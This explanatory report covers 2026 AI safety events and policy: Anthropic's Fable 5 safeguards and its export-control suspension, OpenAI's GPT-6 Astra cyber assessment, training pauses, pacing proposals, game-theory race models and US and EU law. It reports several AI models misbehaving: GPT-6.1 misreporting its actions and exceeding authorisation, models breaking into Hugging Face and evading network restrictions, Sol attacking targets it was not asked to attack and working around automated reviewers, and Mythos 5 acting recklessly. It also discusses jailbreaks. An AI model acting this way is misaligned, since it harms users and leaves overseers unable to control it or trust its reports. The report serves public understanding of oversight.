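Anthropic released Fable 5 sooner than its statements had suggested. On 2 June, a week before the release, the company wrote that making Mythos-level abilities public would require highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop".

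The design of Fable's safeguards helps reconcile the two statements. Anthropic had said safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but not very precise. The company deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who tricked the safeguards would usually unlock something harmless too. It had also doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. The public could use the new model for most purposes, but could not use the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

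Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, such as building the software that trains a large model. The company worried about speeding up other developers that might have weaker safeguards. Fable 5's customers get an older model for this kind of work, while Anthropic's own staff use the stronger Mythos 5 for research and engineering. The restriction may be good for safety, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

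### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, issued the order, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirms that the department sent it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which relies on an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank.

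The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

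Anthropic's main objection was that this gave attackers nothing new. When it tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration exploit. Anthropic also argued that requiring developers to withdraw any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases, since nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

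Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak unlocks something probably harmless that the classifiers had blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

If the tests were accurate, this is a strong argument about the Amazon technique but a weaker one about Fable 5 as a whole, because a bypass that works on easy flaws could be a first step toward one that works on hard ones. The government may have been concerned about that, or it may have had evidence that it didn't share. Most of what is publicly known about its reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale.

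The government lifted the restriction in steps, first letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. In a letter reported by News Anyway, Lutnick said the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted Fable users' ordinary programming work more often.

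Anthropic has since kept the two-part arrangement. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and began moving the Glasswing partners into it. Access to the strongest hacking abilities is therefore less restricted than before, but still limited.

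### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was also concerned about hacking with Astra, but its framework treated cybersecurity as a tracked danger and set out the required response. After several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

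For most of August, OpenAI let staff keep using Astra only for work that met stricter security rules, and paused other work with the model. The rules included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and better protection of the weights. OpenAI also planned to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

The confirmation came on 1 September, with more of OpenAI's evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. During the test it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

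The expert tests were closer to the definition of Critical. Astra built a complete attack on a well-defended browser that worked when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws it found in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Astra could therefore break into at least two hardened systems, but the threshold refers to "many", so OpenAI had to make a judgement and chose the cautious one.

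OpenAI then had to show that it could release Astra safely, with protections against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra fails to refuse.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and placed tempting targets around them, so that a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Another test looked at what a model did just after an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions. The model passed if it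 stopped or found a safer way, and failed if it tried again or worked around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests after the incident and knew what it was trying to prevent. A count of zero is also weak evidence unless many tests were run. Astra behaved worse than Sol in at least one outside test. The Next Web later reported that the UK AI Security Institute, testing with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, had found Astra more likely to carry out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for.

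OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient and began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. It planned to add paying ChatGPT users and other customers over the following days. Like Anthropic, OpenAI released most of the model but kept back its most dangerous abilities. It gave the strongest hacking functions first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work not directly related to security.

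Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI's warning. The safety work probably delayed Astra by less than that, because the model was still in development on 7 August. But OpenAI says it held back parts of both development and release, and the company had a lot to lose by doing so.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next model in the line in October, but cancelled it in late September because tests showed that it was less honest about its actions than Astra and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Such a model can do a lot of damage without any new skills, for example by deleting the wrong files and then reporting that everything went well.

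No outside organisation lost access, since the model had never gone on sale. The announcement was about release, so staff may still have been using the model.

OpenAI reportedly kept the base model produced by pre-training so that it could train it further. The dishonesty may well have come from the later stages of training, as with the cheating that reinforcement learning strengthened before the Hugging Face break-in. If so, OpenAI can redo those stages without paying for pre-training again. This is good for safety, because a company will find it easier to reject a model if it can keep most of its investment.

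OpenAI's restriction has no clear end point, because the problem is the model's dishonesty, which can appear in any task. With Mythos Preview and the first Astra, the developer could build safeguards around a dangerous ability and then release the model for other purposes. A classifier can pass a question about hacking to a weaker model, but it can't filter out dishonesty in the same way. OpenAI would have to train the behaviour out and then show that it was gone, using tests that the model may recognise as tests.

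Developers don't always hold back a model that is less aligned than the last one. Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and roughly equal to Opus 4.8, but released it in both forms. It also found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and that the model's internal activity suggested it recognised these actions as wrong. This doesn't show that OpenAI has a higher standard than Anthropic, because the two companies use different tests and GPT-6.1's decline may have been much larger.

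### Freezes on use and training

The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case of a freeze on use. OpenAI deactivated it after tracing the intrusion to its own agents. The company had never planned to sell the model, so the public lost no product, but OpenAI gave up any further research with it. OpenAI hasn't given the model a public name, so outsiders can't easily tell whether later models descend from it.

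The two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August was a response to the same incident. It covered part of Astra's training and gave OpenAI time to improve its network controls and tighten its alignment requirements. OpenAI held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set a higher standard for their training environments. The largest restarted on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced the pause. On 1 September the company was still holding back some small experimental runs.

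These freezes ended when OpenAI had finished a list of engineering tasks. That condition is sensible because staff can check whether a new network barrier is in place, though it is much harder to check whether the barriers are enough. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a model, possibly in a different run, got around a network restriction, the kind of protection that the August pause was supposed to strengthen. The monitors caught it within minutes this time, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

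The second halt lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. It was broader than the August pause because it also covered testing. It overlapped with the cancellation of GPT-6.1, so for a few days at the end of September OpenAI was both withholding that model from the public and pausing work on its strongest models. Customers could still use the first Astra throughout, so someone who only used ChatGPT might not have noticed either decision.

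Anthropic also delayed a recent model's training by six weeks. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes further pauses, including a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model trains. Anthropic has given less detail about these pauses than OpenAI has about its own, so it is harder to judge how much they slowed Anthropic down.

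According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and later restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced that model on 30 September. Neither Google decision is good evidence of a safety problem by itself, because companies also limit or drop models when they are short of computing power or when a better model is nearly ready.

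### The 2026 cases compared

| Case | What stopped | For how long | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release. Staff and vetted partners kept access | 63 days from the announcement to Fable 5. The strongest hacking abilities remain restricted | Tests in which it found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Public and partner access, plus internal use by foreign staff | 18 days under export controls, with Mythos 5 back at some US organisations after 14 | An Amazon report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
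| GPT-6 Astra | Release, and any internal work that didn't meet the new security rules | 27 days from the warning to the first rollout. The strongest hacking functions remained restricted at launch | Hacking benchmarks and expert tests that pointed to the Critical level |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No end date | Tests showing less honesty and more unauthorised actions than in Astra |
| Research model behind the Hugging Face break-in | All use | No end date | The break-in itself |
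| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | The same break-in, and Astra's growing hacking ability |
| OpenAI's September halt | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model that got around a network restriction |
| Anthropic's training delay | Training of one recent model | Six weeks | A need for more security work, with no incident behind it, according to Anthropic |
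| Anthropic's summer pauses | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Alignment and security concerns |

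## Competition between developers and proposals for common limits

OpenAI's September halt in training came "at a real competitive cost", according to the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November 2026 post by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They give no figure. How much a developer loses by holding back depends a lot on whether it gives up training, internal use or only release.

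### What a developer loses by holding back

A developer that withholds a finished model loses any extra sales the model would have made, and perhaps some existing customers. Those customers may quickly find an alternative. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The developer also loses data on how people use the model, and a small group of employees can't fully replace that data.

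Investors have paid for data centres because they expect fast growth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on what investors believe about AI. Anthropic, now publicly traded according to Hindustan Times, will have to explain any slowdown to its shareholders.

Restraint could drive staff away or attract them. Some researchers want to work where the largest models are, and may leave a company that stops training them. But Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, which often makes those companies more interested in it. Going ahead too fast can also drive staff away. Jacob Coxon resigned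 from Anthropic in September with a public warning about the danger of AI.

Of the things a developer loses by delaying a model, its lead over competitors is probably the hardest to recover. Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei calls "very substantial". He says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

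### Withholding a model without slowing down

A developer that withholds a model but uses it internally gives up sales and user data, but keeps the research advantage. It can also run more experiments with the computing power that would have served customers. Competitors can't train their own models on the model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The developer's lead may therefore grow while the public sees no progress.

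Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases would reduce misuse by outsiders but do little to slow a race in automated research, except that lost revenue would eventually leave companies less money for computing power.

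A developer can slow the race itself only by delaying training or limiting how its staff use the model for research. Both steps reduce its lead, which makes them much harder to take alone.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (perfect safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

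A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by *d* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

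$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

with a maximum of 1. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. A third team raises the risk to 67%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes it completely. A higher *μ* also helps, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses

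$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took any more care, the runner-up would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the average lead is one third, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but a close race leaves little room for safety.

The model is very simple, with one race, one winner, no regulator and no way for the teams to make agreements. Its result about information is therefore a poor argument for secrecy, since companies can't keep a common limit without knowing something about one another's models. Its result about enmity applies more directly. Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed instead of one winning the race. If developers believed this would happen, each would have less reason to take risks to come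 first.

### Two companies and a penalty

A smaller example, with invented payoffs, shows what an agreement would have to change. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or go ahead. Holding back here includes giving up the research advantage from internal use. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
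| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by going ahead (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). B is in the same position. Both therefore go ahead and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios refers to.

Now suppose the companies agree to hold back, and a company that breaks the agreement pays a penalty *F* if someone detects it, which happens with probability *p*. Going ahead is still worth 1 more before the penalty, so it stops paying only when

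$$pF > 1$$

Everyone notices a public release, so a penalty slightly above 1 would deter it. Secret use of a model for research is much harder to detect. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed 10, which is two and a half times everything a company could gain by going ahead alone. A limit on internal use therefore needs much better inspection or a much larger penalty than a limit on release.

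Retaliation could replace a formal penalty if the companies face the same choice every few months. A company that broke the agreement would gain 1 now and lose 2 in each later round, because both would then go ahead. But its competitor would still have to notice the breach, and a company that expected automated research to give it a decisive lead might not care about later rounds.

The problem is easier to solve if companies fear losing control of their own models. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff for going ahead alone from 4 to 2.5. A company then prefers to hold back if the other does, but still goes ahead if it expects the other to. Reassuring each company that the other will hold back could be enough to stop both from going ahead. Altman and Brockman's complaint that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards fits this version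 better than the original.

### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a pledge to pause that applied whatever its competitors did. The company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that he didn't think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

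In the two-company example, Anthropic was refusing to accept the payoff of 0. This is a reasonable position for one company, but it gives competitors a weaker promise to match. Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is large enough, and it is least likely to have such a lead in a close race, where the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

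Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't.

Anthropic has nevertheless delayed training on its own since rewriting its policy. It may now have the lead required by that policy. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as winning the AI race.

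### The July letter and Amodei's September essay

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. The company cited treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model and wanted credible proof that the leading developers had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine.

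Employees of the leading companies made a similar appeal on 28 July, in an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, and acknowledged that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. A copy of the signatory list saved that day, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous, and Axios later counted more than 1,200.

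OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. According to Inc. Russia, he had criticised a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The July letter was easier for a company to support, because developing tools for a slowdown has little effect on a company until somebody uses them. The letter set no limit on training, internal use or release.

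OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a 6 September essay, *An Alien Mind*, that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

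Six days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what misaligned agents could do. He warned that more capable agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

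The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would later seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei didn't want to halt training, and he gave no number for the permitted rate.

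Altman agreed with the aim. In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he says that pacing means accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, and that safety cases and monitoring are worth the delay. This commitment is limited, because a company can follow every safety procedure and still train its next model as fast as those procedures allow.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

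On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggested a way to measure a common limit. He published years of the company's figures for log-perplexity, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity (lower is better).

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason productively in steps |
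| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Pachocki expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

These scores are low partly because OpenAI measures them on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

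Pachocki wants developers to commit to staying at or below an agreed score until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects AI to help with safety research, but not enough to match the possible speed-up in pre-training, where he thinks a rapid series of advances could begin as soon as 2027. Do Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

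Perplexity can be measured before staff start using a model, and it reflects improvements in training methods that a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee made this point in a personal capacity, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The most serious weakness Pachocki admits is that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the models' improvement came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else OpenAI built in that time. The agreement would therefore also need other tests, and those could saturate, which is the problem perplexity was supposed to avoid.

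Mint's *Explained* lists Pachocki's other concerns, including that the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. The score also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. If the floor were a hypothetical 0.60, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 would close about a fifth of the remaining gap, while the same improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of it. Equal steps in the score could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability, and later limits would have to be closer together.

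In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned this into a broader principle. They would limit how capable AI can become relative to people, and loosen the limit as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the two-company example, both *p* and *F* are therefore unspecified.

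### A waiting period for new models

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a few hours before OpenAI's post. In it, he proposes principles for legislation and describes measures Anthropic is taking voluntarily. The measure most relevant to internal-only models is a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants US law to require 60 to 90 days.

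If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, even if all the other work took no time. At today's pace, a 14-day wait would matter much less, lengthening a four-month development cycle by about 12%. The exemption is useful because it lets researchers study the new model while capability work is paused.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei acknowledged Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one he had called for. Competition probably explains the difference. A company may accept a 60-day wait if everyone has to observe it, but not if it would be waiting alone.

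Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. With the delay in pre-training, it is now holding back at all three points.

| Proposal or step | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier letter, July | Tools for a possible later slowdown | The same tools, aimed at automated AI research | No limit |
| Amodei's September essay | A limit on the rate of progress, with no figure | Assessors check safety practices | Common safety standards |
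| Pachocki's November proposal | No crossing an agreed score before monitoring improves | Shared norms for testing a model before its first use | No separate limit |
| Altman and Brockman's post | Proof of safeguards before each threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's own steps, November | At least six weeks' delay for one model | 14 days before a new model helps to build others | General release of new frontier models on hold |

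### Foreign rivals

The most common objection to these proposals is that China would continue developing AI. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed his September essay. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to slow down, and that China's state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

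Amodei proposes slowing China by other means, such as tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft and distillation, so that the United States could be more cautious without losing its lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If so, Amodei's disagreement with those who want a pause is mostly about whether China would join; otherwise, it is about whether companies can build such systems safely at all.

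In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the two countries could monitor each other without any new technology. Inspectors from each would work inside the other's AI companies, read messages and code, question staff, and see what the computers were running. Chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use would help them find hidden projects. Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that this would expose trade secrets by arguing that both governments can already steal most of them.

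This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could verify a slowdown, but it is less convincing about whether companies would let the inspectors in. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't given even invited assessors the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Inspectors from a rival government would presumably meet much more resistance.

### Antitrust law and established companies

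Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact to delay models could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. By November, lawyers were offering the companies advice, as in Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

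Altman doesn't think the companies have to wait for an exemption before acting. He is probably right about publishing test results or letting in auditors, which each company can do on its own. A joint promise not to train beyond a certain score is riskier because it directly limits what the companies can make. So the companies can most easily take steps that reassure people, while a binding limit on training or internal use probably needs government backing.

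A related objection is that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should police itself, particularly under a plan from the company that is winning. Altman himself has said that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for keeping AI in a few hands.

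The objection applies more to paperwork than to a limit on capability. Audits and reports cost every company money, and the expense is harder on small ones. A capability limit first stops the company closest to it, while those behind can catch up. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data (lower is better), according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). A limit at 0.76 would leave Microsoft plenty of room to improve but would already constrain OpenAI.

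Such a limit could still protect the leaders if they had already built models beyond it and kept using them internally. A fair agreement would have to cover those models too. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no policy should systematically disadvantage cautious developers or concentrate power in a few companies.

### Numbers that outsiders can't check

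Microsoft's result shows that another company can at least run OpenAI's test, but Microsoft's AI chief warns that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Scores differ partly because models split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their scores will be 0.9 and 1.0. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference.

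Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better without being generally more capable. A public test set would let everyone compare scores, but it would soon end up in some models' training data. An independent body could keep the test secret and run it on each company's models. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards work that companies promised in the White House Accord. That work would be one place to settle who does the testing.

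The testers would also have to know that a model exists, and a company could use one only internally and never submit it for testing. Records of chip and electricity use might reveal a very large training run, but probably not a model that crossed the limit through better methods alone.

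## What governments can require, see and stop

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report to the state on the risks of models that only their own staff use, but the law doesn't let any official stop that use. Other governments can also learn something about internal-only models, and some can take a model off the market, but they have little say over what a company does with it in house.

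### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

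The company must explain in its framework how it reviews risks and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used in house will get around oversight. The law leaves the company to decide what counts as extensive.

A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The first Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, so their access looks like deployment. This reading supports the critic who thought Anthropic had published its risk analysis late.

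An internal-only model never triggers the public report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state sees only these summaries, which are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses, and they are exempt from public records requests. Anthropic's staff had wide access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a three-month schedule could have left the state unaware of the model throughout.

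Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This category is narrow enough that the Hugging Face break-in may not qualify. No one was hurt, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the break-in would count only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute each of these three points.

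The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the law. The embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it after passage to follow California's SB 53 closely, including on internal use, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, and neither state's law now has a comparable rule against releasing a dangerous model.

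### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than either state law, but it is much less clear about internal use. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

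Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can then ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether internal use can count. The Act defines placing on the market as first supplying a model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company whose staff use a model in San Francisco hasn't supplied it to anyone. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

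The opposing argument rests on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that internal use could be covered if it is essential to a product. The Commission takes this reading in its 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models. But a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

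If a developer uses an internal-only model to write most of the code for its next commercial model, it could argue that the internal model is a research tool that customers never touch. The Commission could answer that the commercial model wouldn't exist without it. The Commission's case gets stronger as automation increases, because a company that can no longer build its products without the internal model will struggle to call it inessential. A model used only for security tests, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, would be much harder to bring under the Act.

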